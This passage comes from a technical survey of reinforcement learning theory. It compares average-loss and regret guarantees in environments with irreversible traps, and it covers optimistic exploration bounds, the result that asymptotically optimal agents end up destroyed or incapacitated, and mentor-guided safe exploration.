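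The same problem affects attempts to derive a regret bound from a discounted one, as Zamir and colleagues do by setting γ = 1 - 1/T. They warn that a γ-regret bound becomes useless under this setting if it grows with 1/(1-γ). For instance, a bound of order √(SAT/(1-γ)) becomes T√(SA), which is more than the total reward available in the run. Their own bound avoids this because it grows with the largest difference in optimal value between any two states, which weak communication limits for every γ.

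Kakade argues for keeping the horizon well below the length of the run. An agent with only N steps of experience in an unknown environment cannot reasonably be expected to find the best policy for N steps. With a shorter horizon, the agent can spend part of the run learning and the rest using what it has learned.

Lattimore and Hutter proved a related limit for long-run average loss. One of their discount functions gives the reward at time k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)). At time t, about half of the remaining weight lies within the next t steps, so an agent at step 1,000 looks about 1,000 steps ahead. With this discount function, no policy can bring the average loss to zero in all deterministic computable environments. With an ordinary fixed γ, some policy can, although no computer could run it.

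The proof is about exploration rather than traps. It uses the actions "up" and "down" again, but "down" now gives a reward of 0.5 - ε instead of 0. An agent with this growing horizon may have to test "down" from step t to step 2t to find out whether it leads to a better reward. During the first half of such a test, the agent's value is at least ε/4 below the optimum. By step 2t, those steps make up a quarter of its lifetime, so its average loss is at least ε/16, however large t is. As before, an agent that stops running such tests may miss a better reward for ever.

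Agents that act at random can get around this limit. The sampling agent of Leike and colleagues brings its expected shortfall to zero without a condition on how the horizon grows. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains the difference. Convergence in expectation allows bad mistakes if their probability goes to zero, whereas convergence of the average within a run allows them if they take up a vanishing share of the time. An agent whose probability of starting a lifelong test shrinks over the years satisfies the first condition, but its average loss is still high in a run where the test happens.

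This is also consistent with the T/8 result for the late doors. Leike and colleagues fix the environment and then lengthen the run, so any particular corridor eventually becomes a negligible part of it. A bound for a given T, however, has to cover corridors of every length.

### Mistakes that keep coming

The cap applies to a single mistake, and m mistakes can add m times as much loss, so the average loss goes to zero only if mistakes become rare enough. Whether irreversible mistakes can keep recurring depends on what they destroy.

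Suppose an agent can initially earn a reward of 1 per step, and each mistake permanently lowers the best available reward by 0.1. With γ = 0.9, each mistake has a gap of at most 0.1 · 10 = 1. After ten mistakes the reward is 0, so the gaps add up to at most 10, the same limit as for a single drop from 1 to 0. The limit would also be 10 for a hundred cuts of 0.01. Because rewards can't go below zero, permanent cuts in the reward level together add no more to the average loss than a single drop to zero can.

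The budget disappears if the agent keeps facing new irreversible choices. Suppose that every 50 steps the agent comes to a new pair of unmarked doors. The room behind one gives a reward of 1 on each of the next 50 steps, and the room behind the other gives 0. The agent then moves on to the next pair and cannot go back. A separate coin flip decides which door in each pair is the good one, so the agent learns nothing about later doors from earlier ones.

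Any agent will choose wrongly at half of the doors on average. At γ = 0.9, each wrong choice has a gap of about 9.95 and a weight of nearly 10/T, and the agent makes one per 100 steps on average. The average loss therefore settles at about 1, out of a maximum of 10, whether the run lasts ten thousand steps or ten million. Each mistake's contribution to the average is still capped, but the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T.

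This environment needs new states for as long as the run lasts. If the states and actions are fixed and finite, an agent that keeps making choices must eventually face some of them again, and by then it can know how they turned out. A choice that never comes up again can hurt it only once. Finiteness therefore partly serves the purpose for average loss that reachability serves for regret. It limits how many new mistakes the agent can make, although it doesn't let the agent repair old ones.

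Average loss can go to zero even with infinitely many states if the agent has a narrow enough list of possible environments. The 2016 thesis reports that this is possible in any countable class of environments, provided that the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. The result does not cover the endless doors, because there are uncountably many infinite sequences of left and right. If the agent knew that a computer program had placed the good doors, the possible sequences would be countable. It could then eventually learn to predict them, but it would never recover the rewards it had missed by choosing wrongly.

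## Guarantees proved for average loss

Guarantees for average loss began with the sample complexity of exploration, which is the number of steps at which the agent is more than ε below optimal. If this number has an upper bound that doesn't depend on how the states are connected, then these steps make up only a small share of a long enough run.

### How an optimistic algorithm limits its bad steps

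The R-max algorithm, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, assumes that an action has the best possible outcome in a given state until the agent has tried it there m times. It then uses the observed averages. Model-based interval estimation (MBIE) uses its data from the first try. Like UCRL2, it plans for the most favourable environment within its confidence margins. Strehl and Littman call this the Pangloss assumption, after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes he lives in the best of all possible worlds.

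A state-action pair counts as familiar once the agent has tried it m times. For MBIE, m is of order S/(ε²(1-γ)⁴), ignoring logarithmic factors. With S = 10 states, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and values ranging from 0 to 10, m is on the order of 100,000 tries per pair.

Strehl and Littman look at an arbitrary step t and ask how likely the agent is to try an unfamiliar state-action pair within the next H steps, where H is a few effective horizons.

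If this probability is at least about ε(1-γ), the step may be bad. But there are only SA pairs, and each stays unfamiliar for only m tries, so the agent can make at most mSA unfamiliar tries in total. If it keeps having a fair chance of making one, it will soon use them up, so with high probability the number of such steps is at most of order mSAH/(ε(1-γ)).

If the probability is lower, the agent is already near-optimal from where it stands. Let ε₁ = ε/3, and let the dividing line between the two cases be ε₁(1-γ):

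1. The planner's environment is at least as favourable as the real one, so the value it assigns to s_t is at least V*(s_t).
2. On familiar pairs the planner's model is accurate enough to change that value by at most ε₁.
3. Meeting an unfamiliar pair can cost at most 1/(1-γ), and the chance of it is below ε₁(1-γ), so this possibility costs at most another ε₁.
4. Ignoring everything after H steps costs at most ε₁.

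The agent's real value is therefore at least V*(s_t) - ε, which means that the step isn't bad.

In the running example with A = 2, there are 20 pairs and 2 million unfamiliar tries. Leaving out logarithms, H is 10 steps and the dividing probability is 0.1, so the agent may spend up to 100 steps for each unfamiliar try. That allows 2×10⁸ bad steps. The general bound is of order

S²A/(ε³(1-γ)⁶)

which is also the order of Kakade's bound for R-max.

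In practice, these algorithms are run with a much smaller m than the theory requires. Strehl and Littman tested R-max on RiverSwim, a row of six states in which the agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward. With γ = 0.95 and rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, the theory requires about 960,000 tries per state-action pair to get within 1 of the optimal value, where values can range from 0 to 20. The best setting in a run of 5,000 steps was m = 16. The good results are evidence for optimistic exploration, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

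### Where the proof does without reachability

The proof doesn't require the agent to go back to any earlier state. Step 1 uses V*(s_t) as its benchmark, so anything the agent lost on the way to s_t isn't counted. A regret proof would have to show that the agent can still get the rewards available from s_0, or from the state the optimal policy has reached.

It also doesn't matter whether the agent can reach every pair. An unreachable pair stays unfamiliar forever, but the agent has zero chance of meeting it.

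The third difference is in how the proofs bound the effect of model errors on values. The proof for UCRL2 uses the diameter. Strehl and Littman use the fact that no discounted value exceeds 1/(1-γ), which holds in any environment, including one with traps.

An MBIE agent that has opened the wrong door has never seen the good room, so its planner assigns that room a value of 10, and the confidence margins leave a small chance that some action in the bad room leads there. The agent tries both actions thousands of times, but it loses no reward by doing so because every policy gets 0 in the bad room. As the margins shrink, the chance of reaching the good room becomes worth less than ε. Without discounting, that chance would be multiplied by the number of steps left, which is how unreachable states kept UCRL2 exploring in the taxi problem. The agent's only bad step is the one at which it chose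 the door.

A trap can also distort the data. Strehl and Littman describe an environment with a single action, in which state 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads with equal probability back to state 1 or into state 3, which has no exit. Suppose the agent waits until it has observed ten transitions from state 2 before estimating the probability of returning to state 1. It can observe the tenth only if the first nine all led back to state 1, so its estimate will be 0.9 or 1, although the true probability is 0.5.

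The proof still holds because such runs are rare. Only 1 in 512 reaches the tenth observation. Strehl and Littman show in general that a learning agent is no more likely to see any particular sequence of outcomes than independent draws would be to produce it, so the usual confidence margins remain valid.

### From bad steps to average loss

A limit on bad steps doesn't yet limit Strehl and Littman's average loss, which uses received rather than expected rewards. Their reduction takes a run of T steps and an algorithm with at most C bad steps, and adds up the possible losses:

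1. Each of the bad steps has an expected shortfall of at most 1/(1-γ). Together they add at most C/((1-γ)T) to the average.
2. Every other step has an expected shortfall of at most ε, so these steps add at most ε.
3. Received rewards differ from expected ones by luck. Each step's luck has mean zero given everything that happened before, and it enters the sum of losses with a total size of at most 1/(1-γ)².
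4. The cut-off at the end of the run, as shown earlier, adds at most γ/((1-γ)²T) in expectation.

Terms like those in step 3, which have mean zero given the past, form what mathematicians call a martingale difference sequence. They needn't be independent. Azuma's inequality states that the sum of T such terms, each of size at most b, exceeds a with probability at most exp(-a²/(2b²T)). With b = 1/(1-γ)², the average luck stays below ε with probability 1-δ once T reaches

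2 ln(1/δ)/(ε²(1-γ)⁴)

For γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01 this is about 92,000 steps.

Reducing the contribution of the bad steps to ε takes a much longer run, with T at least C/(ε(1-γ)). With C = 2×10⁸, that is 2×10⁹ steps, or more than six years for an agent that acts ten times a second. By then, luck adds less than 0.01 to the average loss, and the end of the run adds almost nothing. The average loss is guaranteed to be at most about 2 out of a possible 10, with half of that bound coming from bad steps and half from the others.

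Running the same algorithm for longer removes only the half that comes from bad steps. R-max and MBIE take ε as an input, and once they are within ε of optimal they have no reason to improve. For a smaller average loss, one has to choose a smaller ε before the run starts. He and colleagues work out the best choice. If the limit on bad steps is B/ε^α, the sum of the expected shortfalls is at most of order

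(B/(1-γ))^(1/(α+1)) · T^(α/(α+1))

For R-max and MBIE, α is 3 and the average loss falls as T^(-1/4). Halving it takes a run 16 times as long.

This choice of ε requires knowing T. An agent that doesn't know T can restart the algorithm in stretches, each twice as long as the last, with a smaller ε each time. Wang and Si restarted an algorithm this way to bound regret, and they needed to assume weak communication. A bound on average loss doesn't need that assumption, because the limit on bad steps holds from any state in which a stretch begins.

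Liu and Su point out that the conversion would be better if a single algorithm met the limit for every ε at once. Suppose it had at most B/ε² steps with a shortfall above ε, for every ε. Then the k-th largest shortfall is at most √(B/k), and the average over T steps is at most about 2√(B/T). This bound falls as T^(-1/2), whereas the same count with a fixed ε gives only T^(-1/3).

### From average loss back to bad steps

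Conversely, by Markov's inequality, a small average loss limits how many steps can be far below optimal. In the expected version of the loss with an infinite horizon, the terms V*(s_t) - V^A(h_t) are never negative. If they average L over T steps, at most LT/ε of them can exceed ε, since otherwise those terms alone would add up to more than LT. For example, with an average loss of 0.1, at most 10% of the steps can be more than 1 below optimal. The argument for Strehl and Littman's version must first account for luck, because a few very lucky steps with negative losses could offset many bad ones.

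This direction gives a weaker result, because it limits the share of bad steps in the first T steps but not their total number over an endless run. If the sum of the losses grows as √T, so does the limit on bad steps up to time T. For example, the agent that kept testing the action "down" at ever longer intervals took infinitely many bad steps, even though its average loss went to zero.

The count also ignores how large the shortfalls are, so He and colleagues consider the two measures not directly comparable. The conversions are still valid, but each loses information about how the shortfalls are distributed.

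### Fewer bad steps

MBIE's limit of 2×10⁸ bad steps is far higher than necessary. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) proves a limit of order SA/(ε²(1-γ)³) for a modified version of UCRL, which is 20,000 in the running example. The theorem assumes that each action in each state can lead to at most two next states, and that the algorithm knows which two. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same order, up to logarithms, for all algorithms.

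The improvement comes from accounting for how much outcomes vary. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1, and at each step the agent stays there with probability p or otherwise moves to a state that gives a reward of 0 and is hard to leave. An error of x in the estimate of p can change the estimated value by about x/(1-γ)². At γ = 0.9, the estimate of p must therefore be within 0.01 to get the value within 1. An ordinary confidence margin shrinks as 1/√n, so it takes about 10,000 visits to reach 0.01. But an error in p affects the value this much only if p is above 0.9. The outcome is then nearly always the same, with a variance below 0.09, and a margin that uses the variance shrinks to 0.01 after only about 900 visits.

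For arbitrary transitions, Lattimore and Hutter replace each jump to one of many states with a tree of jumps that each have two possible outcomes. The theorem applies to the resulting environment, which has about S² states, and the limit grows by a factor of S, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the running example, the limit becomes 200,000 bad steps, which the reduction turns into a run of 2 million steps instead of 2 billion. A later algorithm, listed by He and colleagues, matches the lower bound without the two-state assumption, but only when ε is very small.

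### Bounding the sum of losses directly

Bounding average loss by counting bad steps gives a loose bound, because it treats every bad step as if the agent lost the maximum and every other step as if it lost exactly ε. Liu and Su bounded the sum of losses instead. Their algorithm keeps two tables of estimated action values, both starting at the maximum of 1/(1-γ). It alternates between the tables, using each to update the other, and adds a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience of a state-action pair. The γ-regret is at most of order √(SAT)/(1-γ)^1.5. Dividing by 1-γ gives the sum of losses, and dividing that by T gives an average loss of at most order √(SA/T)/(1-γ)^2.5.

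He et al. improved the bound on average loss to √(SA/T)/(1-γ)^1.5 with an algorithm called UCBVI-γ, which estimates the transition probabilities and bases its bonus on the estimated variance of the next state's value. That variance can be as large as 1/(1-γ)² at a single step, but not at every step, because the total discounted reward has limited variance. Over T steps, the variances add up to order T/(1-γ) instead of T/(1-γ)², which makes the smaller bound possible.

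They also prove that, for long runs, no algorithm can improve on the order of this bound. The environment in their proof is a ring of two-state sections. These sections are like the pairs in the lower bound by Auer and colleagues, except that every section has a slightly better action, rather than just one. From the state with reward 1, the agent eventually moves on to the next section. At γ = 0.9, a full circle of ten sections takes about 200 steps.

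Every state in the ring is reachable from every other, so the hardest cases for average loss can occur without traps. Assuming a communicating environment would therefore not improve the worst-case rate, although assuming a short diameter might, because that would exclude the ring.

Multiplying the average loss by 1-γ turns it into reward per step, so it can be compared with regret bounds. The table does this for a run of 2×10⁹ steps with S = 10, A = 2, γ = 0.9 and, for UCRL2, a diameter of D = 10. It leaves out constants, logarithms and early terms, and for the first two rows it assumes the best choice of ε.

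| Guarantee | Order, in reward per step | After 2×10⁹ steps | Needs reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, R-max and MBIE | (S²A/((1-γ)³T))^(1/4) | 0.1 | No |
| Average loss, Lattimore and Hutter, any transitions | (S²A/((1-γ)T))^(1/3) | 0.01 | No |
| Average loss, Liu and Su | √(SA/((1-γ)³T)) | 0.0032 | No |
| Average loss, He and colleagues | √(SA/((1-γ)T)) | 0.00032 | No |
| Regret, UCRL2 | DS√(A/T) | 0.0032 | Yes |

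The bound by He and colleagues has the same form as the best regret bounds for weakly communicating environments, with the effective horizon in place of the span. But it bounds a different shortfall, so a smaller number in the table doesn't mean an agent collects more reward.

The rates may apply only after a very large number of steps. The main term in the theorem by He and colleagues determines the bound only after a burn-in period of order S³A²/(1-γ)⁴, which is 40 million steps here. With the theorem's constants and δ = 0.01, the term that dominates early is enough to keep the guaranteed average loss above 10, the largest possible value, until about 1.6×10¹⁵ steps. Liu and Su's older bound falls below 10 after about 190 million steps. At γ = 0.9, the newer bound never becomes tighter than the older one, because its constants and logarithms outweigh its factor-of-10 improvement. The improved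 rate matters for effective horizons much longer than ten steps, and as evidence of what is possible in principle.

Ji and Li (2023), in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*, reached the optimal rate with an algorithm that keeps no model of the transitions, and so needs less memory and computation. The algorithm changes its policy slowly. Its burn-in period is considerably shorter in terms of S and A, but still longer than the lower bound requires in terms of 1/(1-γ).

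### Comparison with what the agent could soon learn

All these guarantees use the true optimum as the benchmark, and an algorithm that has to get within ε of it may explore for an impractically long time. Kawaguchi therefore proposes a weaker benchmark, the h-reachable optimal value. Starting from its current estimates of the transition probabilities, the agent could arrive at various models after h more samples of each state-action pair. The h-reachable optimal value is the optimal value in whichever of these models is closest to the true environment.

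The agent can't tell which model is closest, so Kawaguchi's algorithm plans with the most favourable one. It acts as if the next h tries of each state-action pair would all lead to the best state. If an action has led to a good state in 2 of 10 tries and h is 8, the planner uses a probability of (2+8)/(10+8), or 0.56. After 200 successes in 1,000 tries, it uses 0.206. This optimism shrinks as h/n, where n is the number of tries, which is faster than the error in an estimate, which shrinks as 1/√n. The agent therefore stops deliberate exploration well before its estimates are accurate, and keeps refining them while it collects reward.

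Kawaguchi's theorem limits the number of steps at which the agent is more than ε below the h-reachable optimum. For small h, the stated limit is of order S²A/(ε³(1-γ)³), but its power of 1/(1-γ) is too low because the proof assumes that values differ by at most x/(1-γ) when two sets of transition probabilities differ by x in total. Suppose a room gives a reward of 1 at every step, and a model wrongly includes a 1% chance per step of moving to a state where the reward is always 0. At γ = 0.9, the room's true value is 10, and its value in the model is about 9.2. The probabilities differ by 0.02 in total, so under the proof's assumption the values would differ by at most 0.2, but they differ by about 0.8. The error counts again at every step, which is why Strehl and Littman's version of this inequality has another factor of 1/(1-γ). With that factor, the limit is larger but still polynomial.

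The algorithm doesn't take ε as an input, so the limit applies to every ε, and the guarantee improves as the run goes on. Kawaguchi turns it into an error bound ε_t for each time t, which falls as t^(-1/3) for small h, and gives the average loss over T steps as

(1/T) Σ_(t=0..T-1) (1-γ^(T-t)) ε_t

with steps numbered from 0. The factor in brackets adjusts for the steps left. At γ = 0.9 it is nearly 1 for most of the run, 0.65 with ten steps to go and 0.1 at the last step.

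A limit on the number of bad steps doesn't really justify an error bound at each time, because an agent that spends a million steps in a waiting room knows no more about the next room than it did at the start. The average loss is less sensitive to when shortfalls occur. Late shortfalls count toward the same limit as early ones, and the sorting argument gives the same T^(-1/3) rate whatever their order.

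If h is large enough, the h-reachable optimum is within ε of the true optimum, so this guarantee becomes an ordinary bound on average loss with ε added. If h is small, the h-reachable optimum may be poor, and an agent that does well relative to it may still have high average loss.

Kawaguchi's experiments measured reward, not average loss. In a chain of five states, the best policy is to move to the far end, but small rewards can lead the agent to stay at the start. The discount factor was 0.95. The figures are average rewards per step over 1,000 runs, measured at step 3,000. A modified chain lowers the chance of leaving the start to 5% per try.

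| Algorithm | Original chain | Modified chain |
|---|---|---|
| Kawaguchi, h = 1 | 0.357 | 0.339 |
| Kawaguchi, h = 8 | 0.343 | 0.715 |
| Kawaguchi, h = 16 | 0.328 | 0.678 |
| MBIE, ε = 0.01 | 0.160 | 0.270 |
| MBIE, ε = 10,000 | 0.267 | 0.697 |

MBIE did much better with ε = 10,000 than with an ε small enough to give a meaningful guarantee. Values in this problem can't exceed 20, so an error bound of 10,000 guarantees nothing. This result supports Kawaguchi's complaint that algorithms with strong guarantees explore too much in runs of ordinary length.

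A small h hurt performance on the modified chain. About 60% of the time, the first ten attempts to leave the start all fail. The planner then estimates the chance of success as 1/11 with h = 1 and 8/18 with h = 8. The agent with h = 1 often stopped trying to leave. A tenth of its runs averaged 0.196 or less, while another tenth averaged 0.772 or more. Neither chain contains a trap, so leaving was always possible, and these results don't test how the algorithm handles irreversible mistakes.

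## What a small average loss does not show

In an environment with a trap, an agent can have a very small average loss and collect almost no reward. Plaut and colleagues object to comparisons along the agent's own path for this reason. Once an agent has entered the bad room, every action is equally good, so it gets the "optimal" reward at every later step and counts as successful. They write that a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Kosoy makes the same point about analyses that restart the comparison in each stretch of the timeline, because the comparison in later stretches starts with the agent already in the trap.

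The theorems on average loss hold in environments full of traps, so Plaut and colleagues are not quite accurate when they list such comparisons among the ways of assuming that all errors are recoverable. But the theorems guarantee little in those environments. At γ = 0.9, opening the wrong one of the two doors adds only 10/T to the average loss, or 0.001 in a run of 10,000 steps.

### A thousand arms and a trap

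In the following example, worked out here from the formulas above, the agent could have known better, whereas the agent at the two doors arguably could not.

An agent faces a slot machine with 1,000 arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 at every pull and the others give 0.5, but the agent doesn't know which arm gives 1. It can also jump into a pit, where it knows the reward is 0 forever. The discount factor is 0.9 and the run lasts 10,000 steps.

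If the agent jumps at once, its only action gap is at t = 0 and has size 10. That gap has weight 1/T, so the average loss is 10/10,000 = 0.001.

If it tries the arms one by one, it makes 499.5 wrong pulls on average before it finds the good arm. Each wrong pull has a gap of 0.5, and nearly all have a weight close to 10/T. The average loss is therefore about 499.5 · 0.5 · 10/10,000, or 0.25.

| Strategy | Total reward | Undiscounted regret | Average loss, γ = 0.9 |
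|---|---|---|---|
| Jump into the pit at once | 0 | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| Try the arms until one pays 1 | 9,750 | 250 | 0.25 |
| Keep pulling an arm that pays 0.5 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5.0 |

The agent that jumps loses everything, yet it has the lowest average loss by a factor of 250. Even when the good arm is easy to find, an agent that makes just seven wrong pulls before finding it has a higher average loss than one that jumps.

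Discounting isn't to blame either. With γ = 1, jumping gives an average loss of 1 and trying the arms gives about 8.3.

The reason is that, over long runs, average loss is approximately the mean optimal value of the visited states minus the average reward divided by 1-γ. An agent can reduce this difference by collecting more reward or by moving to states where less reward is available, such as the pit, where both terms are zero.

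Average loss is therefore unsuitable as a goal, because the algorithm with the lowest expected average loss would be one that jumps. R-max and MBIE don't jump, since they plan for reward and average loss is used only to analyze them afterwards. But the theorem's bound on average loss would be just as good if they did.

### Guarantees that force the agent to gamble

A guarantee of small average loss can also lead an agent into traps it doesn't know about. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and an untried action leads permanently either to a room where the reward is 1 per step or to a room where it is 0. Take γ = 0.9 and T = 10,000 again.

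If the untried action is good, an agent that never takes it is 5 below optimal at nearly every step. An algorithm guaranteed to have an average loss below 1 in both environments must therefore take the action fairly early, with a probability of about 0.8 or more. If the action is fatal, taking it adds at most about 0.005 to the average loss.

The guarantee covers both environments, however unlikely one of them is. If the action has a 1% chance of being good, taking it gives an expected reward of about 100, while the safe action gives 5,000. Regret bounds create no such pressure to take the action, because no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in both environments.

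Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a general result of this kind in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents whose shortfall, measured from the current situation, goes to zero in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program can calculate to any accuracy. They treat both the strong form, where the shortfall itself goes to zero, and the weak form, where its running average does.

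An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed routine of k steps would cause the event with probability at least ε. According to the theorem, if an agent is strongly optimal, every event either happens or stops being accessible, with probability 1. One such event is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer cause its own destruction, so a strongly optimal agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

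For the weak form, the conclusion covers only situations that take up a positive share of the agent's time. It applies to a cliff that the agent passes on every tenth step, but not to one that it passes only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

Both versions rest on the No Heaven assumption, that in the true environment the agent's value doesn't come arbitrarily close to the maximum. (They rescale values to lie between 0 and 1.) The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't do so nearly all the time. The core of the proof is that the agent must try everything again and again. For a routine of a single action and the strong form, it runs as follows:

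1. Suppose the agent stops trying the action after n tries, although the situation keeps recurring.
2. Some other computable environment behaves identically up to the next try, and after that try gives a reward of 1 for ever.
3. The agent never makes that try, so it has the same history in both environments. By the No Heaven assumption, its value stays below 1 by some margin.
4. In the other environment, the optimal value is 1 whenever the situation recurs. The shortfall there never goes to zero, which contradicts the agent's optimality.

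The result extends to longer routines by adding one action at a time. If the agent keeps trying a routine that destroys it with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving j separate tries is at most (1-ε)^j. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 tries and 0.005% after 10,000.

One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An agent that must be optimal in every computable environment would have to test it.

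The theorem does not establish when the destruction will happen. "Incapacitated" can also cover harmless outcomes, such as someone putting a fence around the cliff, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the word doesn't suit a chess program that has no means of destroying itself. The most important limit is that the result depends on the class of environments the agent considers possible. An agent with a narrower class can rule out the environment in step 2, as the agent beside the pit could. But an agent that needs evidence to rule it out can get that evidence only by trying.

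Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs may sensibly stop exploring. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives either 0 for ever or 1 from some unknown step onwards, and the agent initially gives each possibility probability 1/2. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has a rescaled value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets no reward, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give one. Trying again then has a value of at most 0.46, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops.

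If the action would have started giving reward at step 200, this agent falls short by half the maximum value from then on, and its average loss never goes to zero. The agent therefore fails any criterion that requires average loss to go to zero in every environment.

How sensible it is to stop exploring depends on the agent's beliefs, though. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs a "dogmatic prior", which puts most of its weight on environments where any departure from one particular policy leads to zero reward forever. An agent with this prior follows that policy as long as it expects more than a small amount of reward from doing so. It therefore never gathers the evidence that would correct its beliefs, even where every mistake is reversible.

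### The case for average loss

The main defence of average loss is that no algorithm can choose well between doors it can't tell apart. Every algorithm fails to achieve sublinear regret in that situation, so requiring it doesn't help to choose between algorithms.

An extension of the example illustrates the defence. Each door now leads to a hall with ten slot machines, nine of which pay nothing. The tenth pays 1 in the good hall and 0.5 in the bad one. Two agents open the door to the bad hall. One tries the machines until it finds the one that pays, and the other stays with a machine that pays nothing. With T = 10,000 and γ = 0.9, the first agent has an average loss below 0.003 and the second has an average loss of about 5. Neither agent's algorithm guarantees sublinear regret, so that criterion alone does not distinguish them.

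But the two agents still have different amounts of regret, about 5,000 for the one that learns and about 10,000 for the other. So the defence works against regret used as a pass-or-fail guarantee, but regret measured in a particular run also ranks these two agents correctly.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* supports the defence by elimination. It goes through eight definitions of optimality for an agent in an unknown general environment:

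- Getting the maximum reward at every step, or following the true optimal policy throughout, would require the agent to know the environment already.
- Every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. For any policy one can construct an environment that rewards it for ever and punishes a departure for ever.
- Bayes optimality depends on the prior, as the dogmatic agent shows, and a weighted version of Pareto optimality turns out to be equivalent to it.
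- A guarantee with a deadline for becoming near-optimal is probably out of reach in such a large class.
- Sublinear regret is impossible because of traps.

The remaining criterion is convergence to the optimal value from wherever the agent is. The thesis calls this the only criterion that is both nontrivial and objective, but grants that agents which meet it keep some undesirable properties. Aslanides (2017), in *AIXIjs*, a software demonstration of such agents, draws on the same facts but advises taking the criterion "with a grain of salt". He reasons that every policy is asymptotically optimal once it has fallen into a trap, and that an agent can't be asymptotically optimal in uncertain environments unless it explores boldly enough to fall into some traps.

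The defence justifies leniency only towards an agent that couldn't have known better. In the pit example, the agent knew exactly what jumping would do, but average loss is just as lenient. The measure uses only the optimal values of the states and the rewards the agent gets, so it can't distinguish an unlucky guess from a deliberate jump. The defence also depends on the agent's ignorance being fixed. If someone can tell the agent which door is the good one, algorithms differ again, because some ask and others don't.

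### Learning from a mentor

To guarantee low regret when mistakes can be irreversible, the agent needs information it can't safely collect by itself. Plaut and colleagues (2026) give it a mentor. At each step, the agent can ask for help, and the mentor shows what it would do in the current state. The agent starts without knowledge of the environment, is never reset, and never observes rewards.

They define regret against the mentor's policy μ instead of an optimal one. The mentor and the agent start in the same state and then run separately, so each has its own sequence of states:

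Regret = E[ Σ_t r(s^m_t, μ(s^m_t)) - Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) ]

Here s^m_t is the mentor's state at time t and s_t is the agent's. An agent in the bad room is therefore still compared with a mentor in the good one. To bound this quantity, they add and subtract the reward that the mentor's action would earn in the agent's state. The regret becomes the sum of two parts:

- state-based regret, E[ Σ_t r(s^m_t, μ(s^m_t)) - Σ_t r(s_t, μ(s_t)) ]
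- action-based regret, E[ Σ_t r(s_t, μ(s_t)) - Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) ]

Suppose the mentor opens the right door, the agent opens the wrong one, and T = 100. The action-based part is 1, from the first step, and the state-based part is 99, from the later steps. The sum of action gaps used earlier is also 100, but all of it comes from the first step, because an action gap includes all future rewards. The two parts here use only the reward at each step.

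With infinitely many states, the agent can't ask about each one, so what it learns in one state has to be useful in others. Plaut and colleagues assume that it is, and call this local generalisation. Suppose the agent is in state s and copies what the mentor did in state s'. The probabilities of the next state then differ from those under the mentor's own choice in s by at most L times the distance between s and s', for some constant L. The difference here is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability for any event. Their example is two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm and the other 3.1 mm but otherwise alike, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer.

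The algorithm and its proof are easiest to follow with numbers. Take states that vary along one dimension, L = 1 and T = 10⁸, and leave out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the mentor's policy:

1. A component that predicts the mentor's actions asks at random on 1% of steps. That is enough to keep its wrong predictions to about 100 over the whole run.
2. The agent acts on a prediction only if it has seen the mentor take the same action within a distance of 0.0001 from the current state. Otherwise it asks and does what the mentor does.
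3. By local generalisation, a wrong prediction that passes this test changes the next-state probabilities by at most 0.0001. All 100 together make the distribution of the agent's states differ from the mentor's by at most 0.01.
4. Ending up in a different place can cost at most 1 per step, or T in total. The state-based regret is therefore at most 0.01 · 10⁸, or a million, which is 1% per step. The action-based regret is at most 100.

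Nearly the whole bound is state-based. The total risk over all T steps, not just the risk per step, has to go to zero as T grows, because a single departure can ruin the entire run. The agent achieves this by requiring closer matches in longer runs, with a distance threshold of T^(-1/(n+1)) for states in n dimensions.

In general, both the regret and the number of questions are of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

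again ignoring logarithms and other factors. Both are sublinear, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks on a smaller and smaller share of steps. But the exponent is close to 1 when n is large. To bring regret to 0.1 per step, the bound needs 10,000 steps in one dimension, a million in two and 10²² in ten. The agent has to cover the space with examples, and the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier bound for infinite environments in which every mistake is recoverable has exactly the same exponent. This suggests that the slow rate comes from the dimension and not from the traps.

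The theorem also requires a known class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. The agent must be able to measure distances between states perfectly, which in practice means recognising every unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues describe this as a major open problem, and they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

The mentor needn't be optimal, but a poor mentor makes the guarantee weak. If the mentor walks through the bad door, an agent that does the same gets no reward but still has zero regret by this definition.

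### Doing better than the adviser

Kosoy's agent can end up performing better than its adviser. The agent can delegate any decision to the adviser, which then acts in its place. The adviser must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and in every state it must take an optimal action with at least some small probability. An adviser that picks at random among the safe actions meets both conditions. Delegating every decision to such an adviser could give linear regret, so the agent must learn for itself which safe actions are best.

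The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows that hypothesis's optimal policy for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser takes only safe actions. If not, the agent delegates to the adviser.

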